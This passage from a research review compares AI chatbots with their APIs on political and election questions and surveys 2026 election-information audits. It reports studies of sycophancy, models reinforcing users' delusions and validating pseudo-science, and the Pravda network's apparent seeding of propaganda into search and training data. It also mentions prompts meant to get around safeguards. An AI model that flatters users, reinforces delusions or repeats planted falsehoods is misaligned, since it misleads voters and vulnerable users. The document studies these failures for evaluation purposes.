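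Adding the system prompt changed some scores much more than the averages suggest. GPT 5.4 Thinking's AITA score through the API fell from 84.8 to 73.4 percent, close to the 75.6 percent it scored in ChatGPT. But GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3 to 63.0 percent on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which it scored 91.3 percent in ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6's AITA score also moved further from its chatbot score. System prompts clearly affect scores, but the circulating copies did not reliably reproduce the chatbots' results, perhaps because the copies were incomplete or out of date.

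The team then varied temperature, which controls randomness, and a related setting that excludes unlikely words. Neither had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight tests, where GPT 5.4's accuracy changed by 2.2 points. These experiments covered four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gap was already small, so they don't show whether reasoning effort could explain the much larger gaps on WinoGrande and AITA.

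Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining explanations. A company may serve a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in its chatbot, run the model on different equipment, or filter the answers. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that any of their seven pairs used the same checkpoint, so part of the gap may come from comparing different models.

The study also provides little direct evidence about elections. None of its nine benchmarks covers them, and the team turned off or discouraged the web search that a chatbot would normally use to look up a registration deadline. The prompts were not much like a voter's either, since each ARC science question, for instance, came after 25 solved examples. The gap for ordinary election questions with search switched on could be larger or smaller.

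### Gaps in both directions

Other comparisons show that evaluators cannot safely correct for the difference by assuming that chatbots are always somewhat worse.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how ChatGPT responds to people becoming absorbed in conspiracy theories or delusions. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Five of the 14 opening messages were about supposed conspiracies, such as the secrecy of vaccine contracts. Research assistants copied half the conversations into ChatGPT by hand, and the other half ran through the API. Two assistants then marked each reply for negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as pushing back, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

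GPT-4o's negative behaviour averaged 12.70 points per turn through the API and 7.40 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored slightly worse in ChatGPT, at 2.26 compared with 1.95 through the API, but that difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure and could easily be chance. Positive behaviour showed the same reversal, however, with GPT-4o doing better in ChatGPT and GPT-5 doing better through the API. GPT-5's negative behaviour was 85 percent lower than GPT-4o's through the API but 69 percent lower in ChatGPT, so testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement in the chatbot.

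According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to the GPT-5 version currently used in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues note that the API and ChatGPT could still differ in system prompts, filters, tools and numerical precision, and that ChatGPT may send sensitive conversations to another model. The model behind the name also changes over time. In an August 2025 test with the same opening messages, negative behaviour under that name was about ten times as common as positive behaviour. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

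In a larger comparison published in November 2026, Klem and Peters used quarrels from the same Reddit forum. They collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and looked for four kinds of sycophancy, including softened criticism and siding with both parties. When the four kinds were combined, the first three models were more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs. ChatGPT's rate was 82 percent on the website and 64 percent through the API. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on its website, mainly because it sided with both parties in 43 percent of quarrels there, compared with 82 percent through the API. Setting the temperature to zero did not change these conclusions for the three models whose temperature the team could control.

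The two 2026 studies reached different results for one system. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 sided with both parties 24 percentage points more often on the website than through the API, while Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.3 Instant did so 3 points less often. Wang's team used Enterprise accounts and 100 pairs of posts, while Klem and Peters used 1,000 pairs and asked for a verdict without explanation. Any of these differences might matter, as might the dates. A gap measured between an API and a chatbot may therefore not hold for another type of account or another wording of the prompt.

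A test closer to misinformation also gave mixed results. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models validate pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning more validation. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. The default version of Grok on the social network X, which most Grok users there get, went from strong validation to almost none in three months. The API score stayed at 75 throughout, so testing only the API would have missed the change.

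The choice between API and chatbot also affects scores on psychological questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) tested seven models both ways and found lower hostility scores through the APIs.

### Moderation of sensitive questions

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies moderate their public chatbots more heavily than their APIs, by refusing sensitive requests, adding warnings or leaving things out. It used 100 sensitive statements and questions, 20 of them political, such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" In one week of October 2025, the researchers gave each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the chatbot website, typing the website prompts by hand. Two of the researchers, working together, and two LLM judges then decided which answer in each pair was more moderated.

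| Who judged | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive than the APIs, since all three rows point that way. The evidence for this is weak, though the direction is plausible. The researchers saw a difference in only ten Gemini pairs and four ChatGPT pairs, and GPT-4o's split of 18 to 13 for ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5's labels showed a very large difference, but they matched the researchers' labels for ChatGPT's moderation in only 14 percent of cases. A separate classifier that labelled each answer separately found more moderation on ChatGPT's website than through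 its API, but less on Gemini's.

The answers clearly differed in length. Gemini's were 34 percent longer through the API, while ChatGPT's were about twice as long on the website. A judge may mistake a longer answer with more caveats for a more moderated one, or a short answer for a filtered one. The study therefore shows that the API and the website give different answers to sensitive questions, but not how much more the websites withhold. It also covers only two American companies, and Chinese chatbot services have their own political filters.

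### What an API result shows about a product

An API result is direct evidence about a named model with particular settings on a particular date. The tested setup may be close to the real product if that product is a service an operator builds on the same API, such as a county's voting assistant. An evaluator who has the operator's system prompt and documents can include them in the test.

An API benchmark score is indirect evidence about a consumer chatbot. A large difference between two models will probably carry over to their chatbots, but a difference of two or three points is weak evidence of which chatbot is better. The API score should not be quoted as the chatbot's accuracy, even after subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points, because in Wang and colleagues' study the gap for a single system on a single benchmark ranged from 3 points in the chatbot's favour to 28 points in the API's.

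Failures found through an API are still useful for deciding what to check in the product. If a model gives the wrong registration deadline through the API, evaluators should ask the chatbot the same question. They should also ask it when the API answer is correct. Election audits run mainly through APIs can show that a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how many of the chatbot's users receive it.

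## How search and source quality change political answers

When Wang and colleagues compared APIs with chatbots, they switched web search off wherever they could. Many voters will have it on, so the answers they get depend on both the model and the pages the search returns.

### From a question to a set of pages

Suppose that a German voter asks a chatbot whether the conservative CDU/CSU wants to keep sending weapons to Ukraine. Retrieval typically involves these steps, and most of them can go wrong:

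1. The system decides whether to search. If it doesn't, the answer may predate the party's current programme.
2. The model writes one or more search queries, which may leave out a detail, such as the year, or carry over a mistaken assumption from the question.
3. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The list can include only pages that the engine's crawler, the program that collects web pages, was able to reach.
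4. The system picks a few results and extracts passages from them.
5. The system places those passages in the model's prompt, next to the question.
6. The model writes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training, often with links.

A mistake in an early step affects every later one. If the fourth step retrieves a passage from an old manifesto, a model that reads it perfectly will still give the voter an outdated position. A test that gives the model a good passage starts at the fifth step, so it misses most of the ways search can go wrong.

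### Party positions with good and bad evidence

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tests only the last step, what models do with the evidence, so that search failures don't obscure the results. It uses two official voting advice websites, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, where parties say whether they agree with policy statements and explain why. These sites provided 485 positions held by 15 parties in the two countries' 2025 national elections. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each explanation as a passage of four to six sentences that began by stating plainly whether the party supports or opposes the measure.

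Between May 20 and June 5, 2026, the team gave these passages to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash through APIs and asked for each party's position. The passages came in six conditions, one of them unaltered:

| Evidence | What the model received | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A passage stating the party's position | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of clear |
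| Counterfactual | An opposing party's position, presented as this party's | Within 1 point of clear |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A passage rewritten to hide the party's position | 85% |
| Contradictory | The original passage and one with the opposite position | 80% |

Three LLM judges answered up to 12 yes-or-no questions about each response, and the majority decided each answer. The questions cover faithfulness (whether the response reports the evidence accurately and adds nothing), impartiality (whether it avoids praise, criticism and changes of tone) and calibration (whether its confidence matches the evidence). The score for each condition is the average of the pass rates for these three groups, not the share of responses that were correct. For missing evidence, only calibration counted.

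The overall index is the geometric mean of the scores for the different conditions, so one very low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Claude scored 91.8 percent on the index, GPT-5.4 91.3 and Qwen 86.6.

Using the geometric mean barely lowers the total here, because none of the average scores is very low. If the noisy and counterfactual conditions each count as 97 percent, the geometric mean of the six German averages is 90.1 and the ordinary mean is 90.3. The three harder conditions average less than 84. A reader who sees only a total above 90 would not know that the models did much worse when the evidence did not settle the question.

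Averaging the scores for the three groups of questions hides even more. Suppose a model receives two contradictory passages and confidently reports one of them as the party's position. Under the scoring rules, it would pass all five questions on impartiality, two of the three on faithfulness and one of the four on calibration. Its average score would be 64 percent, even though its answer doesn't tell the voter that the passages conflict.

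The three models behaved differently when given no passage. GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position and scored 100 percent. Claude and Qwen scored 83 and 74 percent because, although they usually admitted that the evidence was missing, they often answered from their training anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time for Claude and 79 percent for Qwen. Whether this should count as a failure is debatable, since a voter may prefer a probably correct answer with a warning to no answer. But such an answer could be out of date if the party has changed its position since the model was trained.

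Vague passages caused more obvious problems. Only 61 percent of responses pointed out that the evidence was unclear, and 24 percent added claims that the passages didn't contain. When German passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often followed the first one. The first passage also tended to match the party's real position, so the models may have been following either the order or their training. The preference for the first passage didn't appear in the Dutch test, although the models and conditions ranked the same way there.

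The counterfactual test measures faithfulness to the evidence, so the judges marked a response as correct if it repeated the false position in the passage. In a deployed system, the behaviour that earned the high score would pass false claims from a planted or mistaken page on to voters.

Peters and colleagues also cite earlier evaluations of deployed voting tools and of models that worked with retrieved documents, which found deviations of 25 to 54 percent from the parties' official positions. Those studies used other models and measures, so comparing them with the 97 percent result does not show how much search worsens answers. The team warns that the result under noisy conditions does not show general robustness, since real searches can return vague, contradictory and irrelevant pages at once. No human checked the judges' verdicts.

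### The same evidence without party names

If a model works only from the passage, the party's name should not affect how well it reports the party's position. The team therefore replaced the names with labels such as "Party A" in the clear and vague conditions.

When the evidence was clear, most of the changes were small, with tone the main exception. Models tended to tone down strongly worded positions, particularly those of the far-right AfD. In the German test, GPT-5.4 did this less once the party names were removed. The AfD's score improved most and the centre-left SPD's changed least, which suggests that the AfD's name itself affected how GPT-5.4 wrote about the party.

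This finding is less certain than the others. The judges disagreed more about softened language than about any other question on impartiality, and the German pattern appeared in the Dutch test only when the models answered in English. Gemini's rewriting had also more than doubled the frequency of words such as "massive" and "never", so the models may partly have been undoing that exaggeration. That would affect the overall level of softening, but not the comparison between named and unnamed versions of the same passage.

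With vague evidence, removing the names slightly improved faithfulness and calibration for most parties, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen scored clearly lower on the BSW, a new party. Peters and colleagues suspect that models fill gaps in the evidence with what they already know about a party. They infer this from the pattern of results and did not measure it directly. With no evidence at all, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other German parties, mainly because it answered from its training more often.

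### Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election

The experiment in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) included the search steps that Polistemics leaves out. Miyazaki and Hall asked models for voting advice in the week before Japan's Lower House election on February 8, 2026. Parties had published their manifestos only days before the vote, so models could access them only through search.

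The researchers wrote 1,100 different synthetic voter profiles in Japanese and submitted them through APIs with web search on, repeating them across models and days for a total of 36,300 submissions. Each profile included a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. Most also included the voter's most important policy issue and a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it. The model had to choose one of eleven parties for each profile.

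The five models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched the web and one that searched the web and the social network X. Miyazaki and Hall report that policy opinions changed the chance of a recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic characteristics. This difference is reassuring, because a voting adviser should respond more to opinions than to gender.

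The researchers were more surprised by how often left-leaning profiles led to recommendations of the Japanese Communist Party (JCP). The table shows by how many percentage points some left-leaning opinions raised the chance of a JCP recommendation, compared with profiles that stated no opinion.

| Opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok, web | Grok, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
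| Ban corporate donations | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Keep the constitution unchanged | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Replace nuclear power | 75 | 28 | 32 | 91 | 67 |
| Cooperate with China | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut the consumption tax | 5 | -7 | 6 | -2 | 0 |

The range of 50 to 98 points therefore covers only some of the strongest effects. Across all twelve issues, GPT-4o Mini recommended the JCP to about 29 percent of left-leaning profiles, Gemini to about half and the other three models to about 60 percent. These shares are still high for a party with about 0.9 percent of lower-house seats, according to Hall's essay *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* in the newsletter Free Systems. For each left-leaning position the JCP takes, at least one other party takes the same one.

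When given no policy opinion, the models showed no general preference for the left. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50 percent of cases, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to choose a party in more than half of cases.

### Do blocked newspapers explain the result?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources that models can reach. The JCP runs a free website for its newspaper, *Akahata*, whose articles look like ordinary journalism. Major Japanese newspapers, however, use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to tell AI crawlers to stay away. Hall adds that two of them, Asahi and Nikkei, sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million each. If models can read a party's account of politics but not independent reporting, their advice may favour that party.

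The Japanese Communist Party's (JCP) website was among the most cited sources for four of the five models, and party websites were the main type of source in 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers. Miyazaki and Hall also asked models to label 30 web addresses as news or public relations. The models labelled newspapers and broadcasters correctly almost every time but sometimes classed party pages as news. The researchers acknowledge that this label is not clearly wrong for *Akahata*, the JCP's newspaper.

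Other results count against the explanation. The version of Grok that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers in 48 percent of its answers, more than on any other source, yet it recommended the JCP about as often as any model. It evidently found material from papers that were supposed to be inaccessible. But a link doesn't show how much of an article a model received. Headlines and summaries can still appear in search results when a site uses a robots.txt file or a paywall, so Grok may have had very little of the text.

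The researchers repeated the test with search turned off. In March 2026, left-leaning opinions raised the chance of a JCP recommendation from GPT-5.4 by 56 points with search and 60 without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 43 and 42. Among the original models, turning search off left the effect about as strong for GPT-4o Mini and Grok but weakened it substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini. Search may therefore explain part of the pattern in some models, while in others training is probably enough to produce it.

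The answers about China show the same pattern. When a newspaper asked the parties whether Japan should strengthen relations with China, the JCP chose neither side, while two other parties agreed outright. GPT-5 Mini nevertheless became 60 percentage points more likely to recommend the JCP to a voter who wanted cooperation with China. One possible explanation is that the model associates the word "communist" with China. Another is that the JCP is the best-known party on the Japanese left. Because the model had to name a single party, a slight preference among several good matches could lead it to recommend the same one nearly every time.

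*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), goes further than the data in stating that access to sources drives the results. Miyazaki and Hall never compared blocked newspapers with open ones. A direct test would give the same model two sets of search results, with and without the JCP's pages or the full text of the newspapers. The study's closest comparison added X to Grok's search. This changed each party's overall share by less than two points, but it cut the effect of opposing nuclear power from 91 to 67 points. Sources seem to affect individual recommendations, even when the changes largely cancel out in the total.

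Hall proposes that election authorities publish party positions in a standard format that AI systems can read, and that newspapers license their content to AI companies. Both measures would probably improve the evidence available to a model, but they would do little to change a preference that comes from training.

### What synthetic voters leave out

Synthetic profiles let researchers change one opinion while keeping everything else the same, which they cannot do with real voters. But real voters care about several issues at once, and someone who opposes nuclear power may also want lower taxes. Voters may also rule out a party in advance, ask for reasons or object to the first suggestion. The experiment cannot show how many Japanese voters asked a chatbot which party to choose, how they worded the question or whether the answer changed anyone's vote.

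The instruction to name one party also matters. In the Japanese test, which used the API, GPT-5.4 never refused to name one. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 in a chatbot how to vote in a US congressional election, it declined to recommend anyone and offered to compare the candidates. The two cases differed in country, wording and means of access, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that voters using the chatbot would get the recommendations in the study.

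### The dispute over the Pravda network

The JCP publishes its newspaper openly for human readers, but some websites seem to exist mainly to get propaganda into search results and AI training data. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming".

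NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Moscow-based Pravda network 33 percent of the time. This figure comes from 450 answers about 15 claims, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). According to the full text kept by the AI Incident Database, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 percent of answers and avoided the question in 18 percent. Fifty-six answers, or 12 percent, linked to Pravda articles.

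Academic researchers soon got a much lower figure. On April 22, 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, working in Manchester and Bern, put 13 questions to the public versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 and collected 416 answers (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Five percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

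The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference between 33 and 5 percent, which is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the answers. NewsGuard tested each claim with an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around safeguards. Two thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that he had. Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it, and no answer linked to Pravda.

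Part of the gap also comes from scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov's team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Another 20 answers cited Pravda but called the claim unverified or described conflicting reports. Counting those 20 would raise the team's rate from 5 to about 10 percent, still far below NewsGuard's 33 percent.

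Test dates may also matter, because once auditors publish their questions, later results may partly reflect the publicity. By the time Alyukov's team ran its test, NewsGuard had published corrections of several of the claims, which a chatbot could find. A November 2025 post from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest of two NewsGuard prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot both called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

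The newest evidence also points to lower rates. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a December 2026 study in which leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. This was true for questions about specific Kremlin narratives, and even more so for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier high figures mainly to small samples of questions and models. A larger sample makes an estimate less dependent on a few unusual claims, but the result still depends on which questions researchers include.

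### Topics with few reliable sources

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, where a search engine has little reliable material to return, and not because the network has successfully manipulated the models. The risk varied widely by question, as a table in their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links. On three narrow questions, including one about supposed NATO facilities in Odesa, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers. The overall rate of 8 percent is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks Copilot one of those three questions.

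The evidence for data voids, or subjects with few reliable pages, is suggestive but indirect. Alyukov and colleagues didn't measure how many reliable pages existed on each subject. They also wrote their narrow questions to match Pravda stories closely, which would have helped a search engine find those stories even if reliable pages were plentiful. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, because a propagandist can choose a subject because nobody else has covered it. The researchers think this unlikely for Pravda, which copies material in bulk without concentrating on neglected subjects.

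Two studies from 2026 chose questions where models were at greater risk of repeating false or disputed claims. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers on the contested topics, and the two repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 and 71 percent of them. The think tank Demos focused on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. Of the 3,000 answers Demos analysed from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52 percent directly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

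These rates don't contradict the low ones, because GDI's figure applies to questions that fall into a data void, while Greene and Shapiro's study covers a broader range of questions about the war. In a void, the search often returns a clear but false passage, which is the counterfactual condition in Polistemics. A model that scores high on following its evidence would probably repeat the false claim.

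Counting links to one network can also miss propaganda that reaches AI systems through other sites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports an ISD test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 in five languages. Of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, 18 percent cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, but only two links came from the Pravda network. ChatGPT cited an article by the state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Blocking Pravda's web addresses would not keep out such material because, as an article on the security site Lawfare points out, a false story can spread through so many fringe outlets that AI systems pick it up without using the original source.

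A model may also absorb propaganda during training and repeat it without linking to a suspicious source. None of these audits separated the effect of training from that of search. Some developers take precautions anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites out of a model's training data. The network's 3.6 million articles don't show that it has succeeded in getting propaganda into models, because models don't necessarily absorb what it publishes. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited 92 different Pravda articles.

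ISD's results show how much an overall rate depends on the mix of questions. Russian state sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent for biased questions and 24 percent for demands for material supporting a pro-Russian view. ISD used equal numbers of each, so the overall figure was 18 percent. If 90 percent of questions were neutral and the rest split equally between the other two types, the same chatbots would cite these sources in 12 percent of answers. Nobody outside the companies knows the real mix, or how often people ask about subjects that reliable sources don't cover. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask, so that researchers can weight their questions to match.

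## Voting rules, local detail and language in the 2026 US election audits

The results of voting information audits also depend on the mix of questions and on what counts as a wrong answer. Failure rates published in 2026 for election answers ranged from zero to 90 percent. States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, found no factual errors in its 2026 tests. In ISD's audit, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 29 percent of ordinary English answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), another nonprofit, found that 13.9 percent of answers to voting questions were outdated or inaccurate, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

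The Washington Post tested voter guides written by chatbots and found that 22 percent of the guides that named a congressional district named the wrong one (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The 90 percent figure comes from Forum AI, a company that has experts evaluate AI answers. Bloomberg published it in May in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

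### Who tested what

| Audit | Auditor and its interest | Dates | Systems and access surface | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Nonprofit that works with state officials and wants chatbots to link to their websites | Sept–Oct 2025 and Jan–Feb 2026 | ChatGPT (free and logged out in 2026) and Google's AI search summaries | Standard questions on registration, dates, voting and candidates | 497, then 402 |
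| de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | Nonprofit that studies disinformation | Mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through APIs; Muse Spark in Meta's chatbot | Questions written after consulting election officials | 2,400 |
| Gardner (IFPG) | Nonprofit that hired Dewey Digital, a consultancy; its questions about attacks on candidates covered Democrats | Error rates from October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly through an API | Popular Google autocomplete searches in their exact wording | 151,872 by late October |
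| Schaul and Duncan (Washington Post) | Newspaper with OpenAI and Perplexity partnerships, owned by Amazon's executive chairman | Published October 2026 | Six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Alexa+, Perplexity and Google AI Mode | A request for a voter guide for an address in every US county | More than 3,000 |
| Bloomberg (Forum AI) | Company that evaluates AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | More than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news | More than 12,500 |

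The auditors also graded the answers differently.

| Audit | Who graded | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Researchers, using official state websites | Any checkable claim that was wrong | 0% in 2026 |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | A language model, then seven analysts | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Gardner | Dewey Digital | A stated fact that was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
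| Schaul and Duncan | The Post | The wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Bloomberg | Experts | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% of election answers |

### Three failure rates from the same answers

The failure rate in ISD's English results depends heavily on how failure is defined. The six models each answered 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states, and those 900 answers produce three different failure rates under different definitions.

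| Answers counted as failures | Failure rate | Approximate number out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 6% | 54 |
| Inaccurate or outdated | 12% | 108 |
| Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% | 261 |

An inaccurate answer might invent a required document, and an outdated one might give a deadline from the 2024 election. A voter who follows either may lose her vote, so the 12 percent figure, which counts both, is a better measure of wrong answers than the 6 percent figure.

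Incomplete answers are harder to count. Under ISD's coding rule, they could still cause someone to lose their vote. ISD's summary, however, describes them as accurate but missing useful information, and counts only the 12 percent as able to mislead voters meaningfully. The examples include both kinds, with some answers leaving out a deadline the voter had asked about and others giving only part of a list of accepted identification documents. The share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is probably between 12 and 29 percent.

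The average also combines models with very different results. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while Grok, Sonnet, DeepSeek and Muse Spark were all between 61 and 66 percent. ISD collected Muse Spark's answers by hand and warns against comparing them directly with the others.

De la Fuente and colleagues noticed that the more expensive models gave more complete answers. GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents per answer and DeepSeek 1.7 cents. They conclude that voters without paid subscriptions are more likely to get poor guidance. The audit doesn't test this, because ISD chose models that consumers could use for free, including GPT-5.5. Testing it would require putting the same questions to free and paid accounts.

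### Rules that had recently changed

Many of the errors involved rules that a state had changed. In Arizona, election officials contact a voter whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match their records, so that the voter can fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline for doing this, five business days after Election Day, instead of the 2026 deadline of five calendar days. A voter who relied on the old rule would have expected to have until Tuesday, November 10, two days after the actual deadline of Sunday, November 8.

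In Minnesota, models often said that the witness for an absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has been allowed to serve as a witness since 2024. In Pennsylvania, every model said in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ended that practice in 2025. The Minnesota and Pennsylvania errors make voting sound harder than it is, which may discourage some people from voting. The Arizona error is more dangerous for someone who has already voted, because she may discover the mistake too late to save her ballot. ISD puts all three in the same category, outdated answers.

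The models also did worse when a rule mattered but the voter hadn't asked about it. Utah voters have to put four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can fall back on the signature if the digits are missing. When ISD asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the fallback. On three related questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those explained the fallback. A benchmark of direct questions about each rule would miss this weakness, and a new voter may not know which rule to ask about.

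Results by state suggest that inaccurate or incomplete answers have more than one cause. On Arizona, no model was accurate and complete more than 70 percent of the time, and ISD suspects that the current rules were hard to find online. On Ohio, the best model reached 83 percent and the worst 30 percent, so some models evidently could answer the questions. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, 15 in each language, and ISD asked each question once. The difference between 83 and 30 percent is too large to be chance, but smaller gaps between models in the same state could be.

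Official sources didn't guarantee a good answer, either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, yet GPT-5.5 took 95 percent of its citations from government websites and Gemini took 38 percent. Answers without citations did much worse. Only a third of them were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web.

ISD chose the ten states partly because they had new rules, lawsuits or past controversies, so its rates probably overstate how often the same models would fail nationwide.

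### From half wrong in 2024 to no errors found in 2026

Tests of the models available in early 2024 found far more errors. Teams rated half the answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral inaccurate in AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. When the testers repeated the questions in mid-March, 52 percent of the answers were inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. Llama 2 again invented a service for voting by text message. The testers used APIs, so voters using the chatbots may have received better or worse answers.

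Companies were also restricting election answers at the time. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a study of the 2024 UK general election, mentions that Google limited what Gemini would say about elections in India, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A chatbot that declines to answer can't give a wrong deadline, so a low error rate may partly reflect refusals.

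The same caution applies to States United's finding of no errors in early 2026. In autumn 2025, its researchers found errors in 15 of 216 Google answers (6.9 percent) and 23 of 281 ChatGPT answers (8.2 percent). In January and February 2026, they found none in 402 answers. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes these as answers submitted by users, but according to States United's account of its methods, researchers asked all the questions.

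Many of the 402 answers contained almost nothing to check. Around February 2, Google began replacing its written election summaries with lists of links. States United's published percentages imply that only about 240 answers contained written explanations, roughly 160 from ChatGPT and 80 from Google. At the 2025 error rates, about 18 of those 240 would have contained errors, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. But a true error rate of about 1 percent could have produced the same result.

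The two rounds also differed in their states and questions. The 2025 round covered six states and asked only how to register, when the primary was and when the general election was. The 2026 round dropped three of those states and added questions about polling places, mail ballots, candidates and counting. States United calls the improvement real, and it probably is, but repeating the 2025 questions in the same states would have measured it more cleanly.

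Answers could also be unhelpful even when the facts they stated were accurate. ChatGPT omitted declared candidates from 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor, and only 39.4 percent of all its answers mentioned a state election website. Counting omissions as failures would raise the failure rate from zero to a very high level for some questions. When States United asked Google's AI why the summaries had disappeared, its answer mentioned accuracy and making AI search more profitable. States United treats this as Google's explanation, but a model's answer is weak evidence of a company's reasons for a decision.

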